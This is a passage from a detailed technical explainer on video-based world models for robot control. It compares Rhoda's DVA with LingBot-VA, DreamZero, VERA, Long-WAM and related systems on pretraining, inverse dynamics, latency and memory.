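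Context Amortization closely resembles the parallel form of teacher forcing in *Long-WAM*, and may be the same method under another name. Both keep the history clean and train on every position at once. *Long-WAM* appeared seven months after Rhoda's post, but credits the method to a paper that Zhou, Sun and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in June 2025, nine months before the post. Rhoda may have developed its version independently while working out of public view.

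During video pretraining, *Long-WAM* stores errors the model has made and sometimes mixes them into the history, while keeping the original chunk as the correct answer. This gives the model some practice correcting mistakes without the heavy noise of Diffusion Forcing.

Rhoda also claims to be the first to pretrain a causal video model from scratch. Taken broadly, this claim is hard to defend. Po and colleagues describe an established line of autoregressive video models that turn images into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, as a language model does with text. They say these models often produce worse video than denoising models, and they cite eleven more recent works that combine the two approaches. There is also an earlier example in robotics. ByteDance's 2024 robot model, GR-2, predicted video frames one at a time and scored 97.7% across more than 100 tasks, according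 to Peike Li.

It is more plausible, though not certain, that Rhoda may have been the first to train a large causal denoising model from scratch on web video to control robots. Zhang and colleagues, who have their own reasons to look for predecessors, wrote in July 2026 that most models combining video and action still relied on parts designed for general video generation. This supports Rhoda's account of the field but doesn't establish who was first.

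### LingBot-VA 2.0

LingBot-VA 2.0 is the published system closest to Rhoda's in pretraining approach. Zhang and colleagues at the robotics company Robbyant describe it in the same July paper. Its predecessor, LingBot-VA, was converted from a bidirectional generator, but the team chose to train the new version from scratch as a causal model.

They also replaced the image compressor. Standard compressors learn only to reproduce pixels, so they preserve the pattern on a mug as accurately as its handle. The new one also learns to match the features of an existing image-recognition model, so the compressed data carries more information about what each object is.

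The same component addresses the lack of recorded actions in internet video. A small network compares two consecutive moments of video and summarises the change between them in a short list of numbers, called a latent action. Another network has to reconstruct the later moment from the earlier one and this list. The list is too short to hold the whole image, so it has to capture what changed. The team can then train the main model to predict latent actions along with the video, even for clips without recorded actions.

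Latent actions help the model get more out of unlabelled video, but they aren't motor commands. When a hand lifts a cup, the change in the image may correspond well to the hand's movement. But waves on a beach also change the image, and the network will assign that change a latent action although nobody is acting. The model still needs robot recordings to learn what its own commands do.

LingBot-VA 2.0 trains on a mix of data that changes over time. Captioned images dominate at first, then general video, and finally video with actions. Some of the earlier data always stays in the mix, which should reduce forgetting. The robot data includes the thousands of hours used to train the first LingBot-VA and thousands more from the company's own demonstrations. The team also added thousands of hours of first-person video, with measured hand positions, from more than 600 people working in settings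 such as kitchens, desks and tool benches. The researchers treat the thumb as one jaw of a gripper and the four fingers as the other, so the distance between them gives the robot an example of when to open and close its gripper.

The model learns from the true history, as in teacher forcing, but half the time the team adds a little noise to that history. This is a compromise between Rhoda's clean histories and the much noisier ones in Diffusion Forcing. To discourage copying, the team also has extra parts of the network predict up to three further chunks during training. These chunks have loss weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, from nearest to farthest.

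On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded 93.6% of the time. The first LingBot-VA scored 92.2%, and π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, scored 79.8%. The team also reports that LingBot-VA 2.0 had the best overall results on four tasks with real robots, after 20 demonstrations of each.

These results show that a causal model trained from scratch can control robots well, but not that training from scratch is the reason. The new model improved on its predecessor by only 1.4 points in simulation, and the team changed the compressor, the data and the training objective at the same time. *Long-WAM*, which builds on an existing video generator, reached 94.4% on the same benchmark. Several systems now score above 90%, so the benchmark may be too easy to separate the approaches.

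### What Rhoda hasn't disclosed

Rhoda has not disclosed the size of its models, where its clips came from, how it filtered them or how much computing power it used. Other developers have disclosed some of this. LingBot-VA 2.0 has about 15.3 billion parameters, but only about 2.5 billion are active for any one piece of input. For each piece of video, the network runs only 8 of its 128 small subnetworks, called experts. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), another model trained from scratch to generate both video and robot actions, has 19 billion parameters.

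Filtering could matter a great deal because internet videos contain cuts, captions and special effects, and a model trained on enough of them might learn that objects can vanish between frames. The sources also matter, because if the collection includes a lot of robot footage or first-person video of manual work, those clips may account for much of the model's skill, while footage of waves on a beach may contribute little.

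The computing power needed can be roughly estimated from *Long-WAM*, whose video model took 30,720 GPU-hours to pretrain on about 10,000 hours of footage, or 20 days on 64 NVIDIA H100 chips. If computing time rose in proportion to the footage, 2.6 million hours would take about 8 million GPU-hours. Rhoda's true figure could be much lower or higher, because computing time also depends on the model's size, the video's resolution and how many times the model goes through the collection.

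## Turning predicted video into arm movements

The DVA's second model is an inverse dynamics model, which works out actions from their results, the reverse of ordinary dynamics. It takes in the predicted clip and outputs the motion of the end effector, the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, suction cup or mechanical hand.

Six numbers describe how the tool moves from one frame to the next, three for its change of position and three for its rotation. If the tool is a gripper, a seventh number describes how wide it opens. Standard robot software can then calculate how far each joint must turn to move the tool that way.

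### Inferring an action instead of choosing one

Suppose a gripper hangs midway between two cups. In the training recordings, the operators reached for the left cup half the time and for the right cup the other half. A policy that goes straight from images to actions has to learn this distribution:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the camera image at step t, and aₜ is the action that follows it. The images so far are compatible with either cup, so the right answer is 2 cm to the left with probability 0.5 and 2 cm to the right with probability 0.5. An inverse dynamics model also receives the next image:

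p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

If that image shows the gripper 2 cm further left, the action was almost certainly to move 2 cm left. The clip generated by the video model already determines which cup to reach for.

Without the next image, a network that outputs one action and minimises squared error averages the two options, just as such a network blurs two possible images together. Always moving 2 cm left gives an average squared error of 8, while staying still gives 4, so the gripper stays between the cups. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a similar problem on a real robot, where a VLA often reached between two candies instead of towards one of them, probably because it had learned to average actions.

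Many newer vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate actions by denoising and can choose one cup. But they still have to learn from robot recordings which object people reach for and when, which an inverse dynamics model does not have to do.

The images just before and after a movement may not be enough to identify it. Li and colleagues also give LingBot-VA's action part the earlier images and actions, which can show, for example, whether the gripper has already picked something up.

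### The Minecraft precedent

OpenAI tested this idea at scale in Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a network to learn the game from online videos, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. They paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings it hadn't trained on.

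The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet video with the likely actions, and trained a policy to imitate them. After further training with reinforcement learning, the policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, according to OpenAI.

Baker and colleagues also found that, on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a policy that had to predict the player's next action from past frames alone. Their explanation is that the game's mechanics are much simpler than the range of things people choose to do in it.

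Minecraft is an unusually easy case, though, because every player uses the same controls. A model trained on a few people's keypresses can label a stranger's video, but a model trained on a robot arm can't label a video of human hands. So while OpenAI used the inverse dynamics model to label real videos before training the policy, Rhoda runs it on the robot and applies it to generated clips. Those clips may contain errors, such as a bent forearm, that never appear in real recordings.

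### Ten hours of random movement

In its technical post, Rhoda describes its inverse dynamics model as small and says that about ten hours of data are enough for each type of robot body. The arm can move at random in those recordings. Rhoda also says that the trained model works across tasks and on other robots of the same type. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda needs eight to ten hours of robot data to teach a fairly complex task, but those hours are separate from the ten used for the inverse dynamics model.

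Random movement makes sense as training data because the model doesn't need information about the robot's goal. Moving the gripper 2 cm to the left looks much the same whether the robot is reaching for a cup or moving at random, and a script can generate such movements without an operator. But a randomly moving arm will rarely lift a heavy box or push a plug into a socket, so the model may have few examples of how contact changes a movement. Moving a camera also changes how every movement looks.

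The closest outside test of Rhoda's design is MIT's VERA, which also pairs a video model with a separate inverse dynamics model. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA and cites Rhoda's system as encouraging evidence for this approach. VERA's inverse dynamics model learns a Jacobian, which gives how far each pixel would move in response to a small change in each of the robot's commands.

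Suppose turning an arm's shoulder by one degree moves its elbow 4 pixels across the image and its gripper 8 pixels. Turning the elbow joint by one degree moves the gripper 4 pixels and leaves the elbow where it is. If the predicted clip shows the elbow moving 8 pixels and the gripper 20, the shoulder must turn two degrees. That moves the gripper 16 pixels, so the elbow joint must turn one degree to move it the other 4. VERA does this with every pixel at once and looks for the commands that fit best.

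With this method, VERA succeeded in 94% of attempts with a simulated arm and 70% with a simulated 16-joint hand. The team also tried a plain network, modelled on the one in UniPi, that took two frames and output an action. With the same video model, this network never succeeded at either task. On a simpler pushing task, it reached 74.4%, compared with 92.5% for the Jacobian version.

Ten hours may therefore be enough for one design and far too little for another. The Jacobian itself may not explain the difference, however. A third version, given the measured pixel motion but no Jacobian, reproduced the simulated arm's actions more accurately than VERA's version did, though the team reported no success rate for it.

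VERA offers less support for Rhoda's claim about random movement. Its controlled test of data that a robot generates by itself used simulated two-dimensional fingers, while its real arm learned from DROID, a public dataset recorded by human operators.

### Movements that the clip doesn't show

An inverse dynamics model can recover only what the clip shows. In the Jacobian example, if a box hides the gripper and only the elbow is visible, the model can still work out the shoulder's movement. But turning the elbow joint doesn't move any visible pixel, so any elbow angle would fit the clip equally well. Measuring the robot's joint angles would show where the hidden gripper is now, but not where the clip puts it next. More cameras help, especially one on the wrist, but a robot's own arms often block the view. *Cosmos Policy* gives this as one reason it was hard to predict what would happen when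 a two-armed robot opened a small plastic bag, a task in which success could depend on a millimetre.

Force is harder to recover. When a robot presses a stiff switch, neither the switch nor the robot's finger moves until the switch gives way, whether the finger pushes with 5 newtons or 25. If the model detects no motion and outputs none, the finger will rest on the switch without pressing it. VERA's translation gets worse when little moves in the image, and it can't infer forces from images alone. For factory work such as fitting tight parts together, the missing force information seems a more serious problem than a hidden gripper, because another camera wouldn't solve it.

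A generated video can also show a movement the robot cannot make. The arm may bend between its joints or jump from one place to another. The inverse dynamics model will still output commands, but they may be jerky or too fast for the motors.

### Rewarding clips that an arm can follow

In March 2026, a team in Shenzhen proposed correcting the video model itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, call their method Executable Video Alignment, or EVA. It works like this:

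1. Train an inverse dynamics model on robot demonstrations, then freeze it.
2. Have the video model generate eight clips for the same scene and instruction.
3. Convert each clip into joint commands with the frozen model.
4. Lower a clip's score for sudden changes in speed or acceleration, and for breaking the robot's limits on either.
5. Adjust the video model to make clips like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

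On the team's real robot, for example, the joint at the base of each arm can turn at most 180 degrees per second. The clips run at 16 frames per second, so if that joint turns 15 degrees between one frame and the next, it would have to move at 240 degrees per second, and the clip loses points. The robot doesn't have to try any of the clips during this training.

Success rates rose by six to eight percentage points on every set of simulated tasks:

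| Simulated tasks | Success before EVA | Success after EVA |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (21 tasks) | 45.8% | 52.3% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 63.5% | 70.0% |

Wang and colleagues used the same inverse dynamics model to score the clips and control the robot. They found almost the same gain on RoboTwin, from 43.5% to 49.7%, when the robot was controlled by a different inverse dynamics model that had played no part in the scoring. This suggests that the video model hadn't merely learned to suit the scoring model's quirks. Success also improved on the real robot. Smoothing the commands after generating the clip didn't help, probably because it also distorted movements that the task required.

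EVA mainly improves how the arm moves. Raters judged the arm's motion plausible in 91.4% of clips, up from 70.5%, while the share with plausible contact and object motion rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%. The score used in training doesn't measure friction, force, or whether the task gets done. Clips in which the arm hardly moves score well, and the video model began to produce them when training went on too long. The team stopped training before this became a lasting problem.

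The success rates are low by current standards. The first LingBot-VA scored about 92% on RoboTwin, but it trained on roughly 550 demonstrations per task, compared with 50 for EVA. EVA also failed all 50 attempts to hand a block from one gripper to the other. π₀, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, completed that task about 23 times in 50 after training on it alone.

### Generating video and actions in one model

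Another solution is to train one model on video and actions together, so that it learns what its robot can do while it learns to predict. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA built on the Wan video generator. DreamZero starts with noise in place of the future frames and the actions, and removes it from both in the same steps. Its formula still splits into a video prediction and an inverse dynamics model, as the DVA's does, but one network learns both.

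DreamZero trained on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot in places such as homes, shops and offices. Ye and colleagues then tested it in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On familiar kinds of tasks, it averaged 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On tasks missing from its training data, such as untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3% for the best VLA. Partial credit makes these scores higher than full success rates would be. On a different robot, DreamZero averaged 49% on unfamiliar tasks but fully completed only 22.5% of its attempts.

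Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video. If the clip showed a mistake, the robot usually carried it out faithfully.

LingBot-VA keeps video and actions more distinct. Li and colleagues arrange them in one sequence, with a few actions after each video frame. Two connected networks process the sequence, a large one for video and a much narrower one for actions. Like the DVA, LingBot-VA predicts the video first, but its video network also takes past actions as input. After 50 demonstrations of each task, it beat π0.5 on all six real-robot tasks, including folding clothes and inserting tubes.

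Using separate networks for video and actions improved the results only slightly. When the team used one set of weights for both, average success on RoboTwin fell from 92.93% to 92.15%, and training was less stable.

*Cosmos Policy* has the simplest design. It starts from a video generator with 2 billion parameters and keeps its architecture unchanged. It rescales an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, to the range the model uses for compressed images, then repeats the numbers until they fill a frame. The model learns to denoise this frame along with the real ones in a single round of training on robot demonstrations. It succeeded 98.5% of the time on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it averaged 93.6 out of 100, the highest score among the policies compared.

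*Cosmos Policy* can also predict what an action would lead to and how well it would turn out, so it can compare several candidates before moving, much like the planners that preceded UniPi. After the model was trained on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, comparing candidates raised its score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, but each decision took about five seconds.

### What Rhoda gains and loses by keeping them apart

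The VERA experiments include the most direct comparison of the two approaches. VERA and DreamZero both use 14-billion-parameter video models, and the versions tested were both trained on DROID. On simple instructions to push or pick up an object, DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and π0.5 30%. When VERA failed, the predicted video consistently showed the task being completed, but the inverse dynamics model didn't reproduce the movement accurately enough.

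VERA did better than DreamZero when the instruction required some reasoning, such as pressing the button that matched the colour of a wrench. DreamZero often went for the wrong object. When VERA's team hid a button behind a wall, where only one of three cameras could see it, DreamZero's predicted video did not show the robot finding and pressing it. VERA's team suggests that training a video model to output actions weakens some of what it learned from video. The results fit that explanation, but VERA's team chose the tests, and the two video models differ in other ways.

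If this pattern holds more widely, keeping the video model separate from the inverse dynamics model preserves the video model's broader knowledge but makes small errors in movement more likely. That trade-off suits factories poorly, because their instructions rarely change and a few millimetres can matter. Rhoda can reduce the problem by improving its inverse dynamics model, and generating a new clip several times a second gives the robot chances to correct itself. The DVA also needs a usable clip, whereas some joint models can run without generating video.

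Keeping the video model separate from the inverse dynamics model makes failures easier to trace. If the predicted video shows the gripper closing on the cup but the real gripper closes beside it, the error is probably in the inverse dynamics model, and engineers can retrain that model without changing the video model. They can also replace the video model with a better one and keep the rest. *mimic-video* (2025) takes a related approach, keeping its video model frozen while a separate part learns the actions.

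The largest potential saving is in training data. A joint model needs recordings that pair video with actions, and usually instructions as well. Rhoda's video model can learn from video alone, and its inverse dynamics model needs recorded actions, but the robot doesn't have to be performing a purposeful task. This would be particularly useful if Rhoda licenses its system to other robot makers, since each new type of arm would need its own inverse dynamics model. VERA showed that the same video model can work with two very different machines, an arm and a many-jointed hand, when each has its own inverse dynamics model.

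The video model still has to generate convincing clips of each robot, though, so VERA's video model needed footage of both. Joint models can also adapt to a new robot with little data. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero using 30 minutes of unstructured recordings, whereas Rhoda quotes ten hours for its inverse dynamics model alone.

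## Keeping the robot moving while the model computes

Generating a clip and translating it into commands takes time. In the simplest arrangement, which is synchronous, the robot takes an image, waits for the model, carries out the movement and repeats the cycle. If each prediction took a quarter of a second to compute and supplied half a second of movement, the arm would stand still a third of the time. The pauses also change how the robot moves. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, note that this creates a distribution shift, since the policy learned from recordings without such pauses.

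In Rhoda's solution, which it calls Leapfrog Inference, the model computes the next prediction while the robot carries out the current one. The arm then switches to the new prediction without stopping.

By the time a new clip is ready, the image it starts from is out of date. If the gripper is moving right at 20 cm per second and the clip takes a quarter of a second to compute, the gripper will have moved 5 cm. The robot therefore has to skip the start of the clip. This only works if the skipped part matches what the arm did in the meantime. If the clip showed the arm turning left straight away, skipping ahead would make the arm jump.

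Rhoda addresses this by including the action under way as an input to each new prediction. The prediction then starts with the movement the robot is already making and continues from there. This gives the DVA action input, but only for a movement the robot is already carrying out.

### How far ahead a prediction has to reach

Whether the arm can move continuously depends on three durations:

- The horizon H is how far ahead a prediction reaches, counted from the image it starts from.
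- The latency L is the time from that image until the robot has usable commands.
- The interval S is the time between the starts of successive predictions.

Suppose one prediction starts at time zero, so it runs out at time H. The next starts at time S and is ready at time S + L. The robot has only the first prediction to follow until then, so continuous motion requires

H ≥ L + S

Wooten gave Koetsier two rounded figures that can illustrate this. Each prediction reaches about half a second ahead, and the video model runs twice as fast as real time, so a half-second clip takes 0.25 seconds to generate. If nothing else adds to the latency and the model starts each clip as soon as it finishes the last, then L and S are both 0.25 seconds, and a horizon of 0.5 seconds is just enough:

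| Prediction | Starts (s) | Ready (s) | Robot follows it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.00 |

The robot uses only the second half of each clip, and there is no margin for delay. These numbers are illustrative, because Rhoda has published no measured latency. The actual latency also includes the time needed to read the cameras and run the inverse dynamics model.

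If a network connection adds 0.1 seconds, L rises to 0.35 seconds and, with S unchanged, the horizon has to be 0.6 seconds. But a longer clip usually takes longer to generate. At twice real-time speed, a 0.6-second clip takes 0.3 seconds to generate, which raises L to 0.4 seconds. S also rises, to 0.3 seconds, so the required horizon becomes 0.7 seconds. Lengthening the clip never makes it long enough, because L + S always equals the clip's length plus the network delay.

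Faster generation closes the gap. If the model generated a half-second clip in 0.2 seconds, L would be 0.3 seconds and S would be 0.2, which is again just enough. Rhoda could also use a second processor to start a new clip before finishing the first, which would shorten S without changing L.

### How quickly the robot can react

A robot that never pauses can still be slow to respond to an unexpected change. If somebody knocks the cup just before the camera takes the image for a new prediction, the robot can respond after L, or 0.25 seconds in the first example. A knock just after that image doesn't affect its plan until the following prediction is ready, which takes L + S, or 0.5 seconds. With the network delay and the faster model, the delay before a response would range from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

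The fastest conveyor in *Long-WAM*'s robot tests moved at 7.5 cm per second. If such a belt stopped without warning, the gripper could be aiming almost 4 cm past the object by the time of the first correction, half a second later. Steady movement is easier to handle because the model can use the object's speed in recent frames to predict where it will be.

### What can run in a data centre

Wooten told Koetsier that the video model can run on the robot or in the cloud. It makes predictions only a few times a second, and each one reaches far enough ahead to still be useful if, in his example, sending it to the robot and processing it takes 100 milliseconds.

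By the rounded figures, that is true but not quite enough for continuous motion. A clip that is ready after 0.25 seconds and arrives 0.1 seconds later has 0.15 seconds left. The next clip arrives 0.25 seconds after the first, so the arm would have nothing to follow for the last 0.1 seconds. Rhoda's model may well be faster than "twice real time" suggests, or its predictions may be a little longer.

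Low-level control, which keeps the motors on course, has to run on the robot, Wooten said. The robots that Black and colleagues used take a new command every 20 milliseconds, and the local network alone added a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds. A model that predicts half a second ahead can tolerate that delay, but a controller that corrects the motors from their latest readings would spend most of its cycle waiting.

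A data centre can provide large chips that the robot doesn't have to carry or power, but network delays vary. The Motubrain Team (2026), in *World Action Models in Real Time*, warns that if a prediction arrives later than the controller expected, the controller joins it at the wrong point and the arm jumps. Blending the old and new movements doesn't fix this. An early arrival does little harm, so it makes sense to overestimate the delay, as the software from Black and colleagues does by planning for the longest of its recent delays. If the connection fails, a robot with the half-second horizon in the first example would reach the end of its prediction within a quarter of a second and would need a safe way to stop.

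### Joining one prediction to the next

VLAs that predict action chunks face the same problem. Black and colleagues illustrate it with an arm that has to pass an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the top, but the next one, computed from a newer image, takes it underneath. Either route would work, but switching abruptly between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them can send the arm toward the obstacle.

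Their solution is real-time chunking, which treats the new chunk like a photograph with a missing area to fill in:

1. Estimate how many actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and freeze them.
2. While denoising the new chunk, steer its beginning to match the frozen actions.
3. Steer the next part toward the remaining actions in the old chunk, but more weakly the further ahead they are.
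4. Generate the rest freely.

Real-time chunking has the same timing condition as Rhoda's method, written in control steps. Black and colleagues tested it with π0.5 on a two-armed robot, in tasks that included striking a match to light a candle and plugging in a network cable. They added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With real-time chunking, the robot completed work at the same rate regardless of the added delay, while with synchronous control it became steadily slower. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so hard that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

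These tests had far more time to spare than the Rhoda example. π0.5 predicts one second of actions, and the total latency was about 0.12 seconds, rising to 0.32 with the largest added delay. New chunks could therefore start up to 0.68 seconds apart even in the slowest case. Generating actions takes much less computation than generating video, so the same condition is harder for a system like the DVA to meet.

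Steering the denoising process takes extra computation, which raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, move this work into training. They give the model the first few actions of a recorded chunk without noise and train it to denoise only the rest. They vary the number of noise-free actions to imitate different delays. When the model runs on the robot, it receives the actions the robot has already committed to instead of recorded ones.

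With a newer VLA, π0.6, running on a remote server, the trained version had a total latency of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original. The two had similar success rates and speeds at building cardboard boxes and making espresso, but the trained version did better in simulation when delays were long. It appears to be the published method most similar to Rhoda's action conditioning, although it doesn't predict video. Developers have to choose the range of delays before training, so a slower network could later cause delays outside that range.

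The Motubrain team compared six ways of running a world-action model on a two-armed robot with a delay of about 0.8 seconds. Four of them show the main trade-offs. The scores are out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Method | Picking objects off a conveyor | Putting a block into a slot | Putting food into a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each prediction | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
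| Switch abruptly | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Blend old and new actions during denoising | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Train with committed actions as input | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Each score averages only five attempts, so the gap between 72.5 and 70 means little, but the differences on the conveyor are unlikely to be due to chance. Waiting worked well when nothing moved by itself, but it was slow. The microwave task took 85 seconds, compared with 69 for the method trained on committed actions. Blending produced smooth movements that were too imprecise for the slot. The original form of real-time chunking scored just 30 on the conveyor, much lower than Black and colleagues' tests would suggest. The Motubrain team found that this method's steering didn't reliably make successive chunks consistent, and that the extra computation lengthened the delay.

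Conditioning on earlier actions can also do harm. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the new prediction should differ from the old one, but the committed actions pull it back toward the original path. The team calls this an open problem. It presumably affects Leapfrog Inference too, although in the Rhoda example the commitment lasts only a quarter of a second.

### Long-WAM's test without pauses

*Long-WAM* does without any of these methods. The controller drops the part of the new chunk that is already out of date and switches directly to the rest. It doesn't blend the two chunks or give the model the actions under way. The researchers ran three models like this on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. They also measured how far successive chunks disagreed about the same moments, with zero meaning perfect agreement:

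| Model | Success with pauses | Success without pauses | Disagreement between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-WAM | 94.4% | 94.2% | 0.025 |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 76.4% | 0.073 |
| LingBot-VA | 92.2% | 46.7% | 0.143 |

The models whose chunks disagreed more also had larger drops in success. When two predictions agree about the next half second, they can be joined without correction. *Long-WAM* attributes this agreement to its video model, whose predictions continue smoothly from the camera history. That history probably supplies some of the information that Rhoda provides explicitly, since 2.4 seconds of images show which way the arm is moving. The model also receives the robot's current joint positions.

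Predicting video isn't enough by itself. LingBot-VA predicts video before actions but lost the most, while Fast-WAM, which doesn't generate video when it runs, lost less. Predicting the video first doesn't seem essential, since a version of Long-WAM that denoises video and actions together lost only 0.4 points. *Long-WAM*'s explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in many ways, and the test didn't isolate the effect of video pretraining.

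LingBot-VA can also do better than that result suggests. In their own test on the easier half of the benchmark, Li and colleagues found that success fell from 92.9% to 74.3% when they removed the pauses in the simplest way. The model tended to continue its own earlier prediction and ignore the newest camera image, so mistakes accumulated. They then had the model use the latest real image and the actions under way to predict what the scene would look like after those actions, and start its next prediction from there. With this correction, success recovered to 90.4%, and the robot finished tasks about twice as fast as with pauses. On the longest tasks, which have three steps, success rose from 32.9% to 85.6%.

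This is good evidence for Rhoda's choice, because the correction also relies on the action under way. LingBot-VA 2.0 still uses a version of the correction, and Zhang and colleagues report that the system can carry out up to 225 actions per second. VLA researchers have developed similar corrections. *VLASH* (2025) adds the pending movements to the robot's current position to calculate where the arm will be when the new chunk takes effect. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) uses the movements since the last processed image to update the model's stored information about the scene, then adjusts the unused part of the old plan.

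Long-WAM succeeded without action conditioning, so Rhoda might not strictly need it. Both companies' video models had causal pretraining, which may help successive predictions agree. But conditioning is a sensible safeguard, given how badly LingBot-VA did without its correction.

Simulated tests like these can measure what a robot loses by moving while it computes, but they tend to miss what it gains. A simulator can pause while a synchronous model computes, so waiting doesn't lower the robot's score. In one such comparison, *SplineWAM* (2026) reports that an ordinary action-chunking policy's score fell from 69.1% to 65.1% on RoboCasa when it ran without pauses, even with real-time chunking. A real conveyor keeps moving while the robot waits, which is why the synchronous robot in the Motubrain test scored only 20.

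### Making the computation faster

The time available for computing depends on the overlap between successive chunks. Long-WAM's controller uses up to 24 steps of each chunk. In the main test, it started the next prediction after 12 steps, which left 12 steps to finish it. Starting after 16 steps cut the disagreement between chunks to about a quarter of its level in the main test and raised the success rate slightly, to 95.0%. Starting after 20 smoothed the joins a little more, but the success rate fell to 94.3%, perhaps because the robot was making new decisions less often.

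A shorter overlap requires a faster model. To save time, Long-WAM processes camera images as they arrive, stores many of the video model's numbers in four bits instead of sixteen, and never turns the predicted future into a finished picture. On an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, these and other optimisations cut the time to generate a chunk from 356 milliseconds to 107, including the video prediction. The success rate fell from 94.4% to 93.5%. A longer camera history increases the computing time.

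The same model takes 328 milliseconds on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and 379 on a Jetson AGX Thor, which NVIDIA makes for use inside robots. At 20 control steps per second, an overlap of four steps leaves 200 milliseconds for the model to compute. The graphics card can meet that deadline, but the other two need an overlap of about eight steps, or 400 milliseconds, which would leave Thor only about 20 milliseconds for everything else. A remote graphics card with a 100-millisecond network delay would deliver a chunk after about 207 milliseconds, well before Thor could compute one on the robot.

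## Remembering earlier steps and following a demonstration

A longer camera history slows each prediction, but a robot often needs it to work out what it has already done. Rhoda's main example is returns processing, the warehouse job of handling goods that customers have sent back. Suppose an item lies on the table beside an open box. The robot may have just taken the item out, or it may have finished with the item and be about to repack it. The camera images could be almost identical in both cases, but the right movement is different.

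Researchers call this state aliasing, and it leads to mistakes. In *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), two-armed robots carried out long assembly jobs in which several stages looked alike. Robots with little or no memory made movements that belonged to another stage, or skipped stages. When the drill missed a screw in the roof of a toy vehicle, these robots went on to the next stage as if they had tightened it.

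Most VLAs have this weakness. According to Jiang and colleagues, they usually take in only the current image or two to eight recent ones. Rhoda reports in its technical post that the DVA's context holds hundreds of frames. At ten frames per second, for example, 300 frames would cover half a minute.

A robot could instead keep short written notes, such as "item checked". These may be enough for a checklist, but *MomentMem* (2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks where notes aren't enough, because the robot has to remember precise visual details it saw only briefly. For example, a note that a part was "near the corner" wouldn't be precise enough for the robot to put it back in exactly the same place.

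### How past frames stay available

In a transformer, each piece of an image produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of a new piece with the keys of all the pieces it can draw on, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result for a query q is

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

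Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of piece i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the new piece shows an empty box, it might closely match an image from ten seconds ago of the robot lifting something out of that box.

In a causal model, the keys and values of an old frame depend only on that frame and the ones before it, so later frames can't change them. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. If the history holds 300 frames and the cameras supply eight more, the network processes only the eight new frames and looks up the stored keys and values for the rest, instead of processing all 308. A bidirectional model can't do this, because each new frame would change the keys and values of all the older ones.

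Even with a cache, the delay grows with the length of the history, as Jiang and colleagues point out, because new frames still have to be compared with everything in storage. Stored keys and values can also go out of date. *Long-WAM* feeds the robot's latest joint positions into the network that processes the images, so the keys and values of old frames can change whenever the arm moves. Dropping the oldest frames can cause the same problem. Long-WAM therefore reuses its cache within a single prediction and rebuilds it for the next one.

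### The shell game and the eight-frame comparison

Rhoda demonstrates its model's memory with a shell game, in which a person hides an object under one of several identical cups and moves the cups around. The final image doesn't show where the object is. To pick the right cup, the robot has to use earlier frames, including those that show the object being hidden and each swap.

Rhoda AI also compares two versions of its system on returns processing, one with the full history and one with only the last eight frames, which would be less than a second at ten frames per second. The eight-frame version repeated steps it had already finished.

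Both demonstrations are videos without trial counts. In a shell game with three cups, a robot that guessed would be right a third of the time, so one success would prove little. Five in a row would happen by luck only once in 243 tries. The returns video is more convincing because the robot failed in the way that state aliasing predicts. Eight frames is also a reasonable stand-in for other systems, since it is at the top of the range that Jiang and colleagues give for VLAs with a short history. But the video doesn't show how often either the short-history version or the full version failed.

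Other researchers have measured the effect on physical robots. *MemoryVAM* (2026) tested a video-based policy on tasks where the current image didn't show how far the robot had progressed. With memory, the policy succeeded in 78.0% of attempts on average across five test settings, while a policy without memory did far worse. *MemoryWAM* (2026), which cites Rhoda's post, reports that a world-action model with lasting memory beat VLAs and other world-action models on such tasks, in simulation and on real robots.

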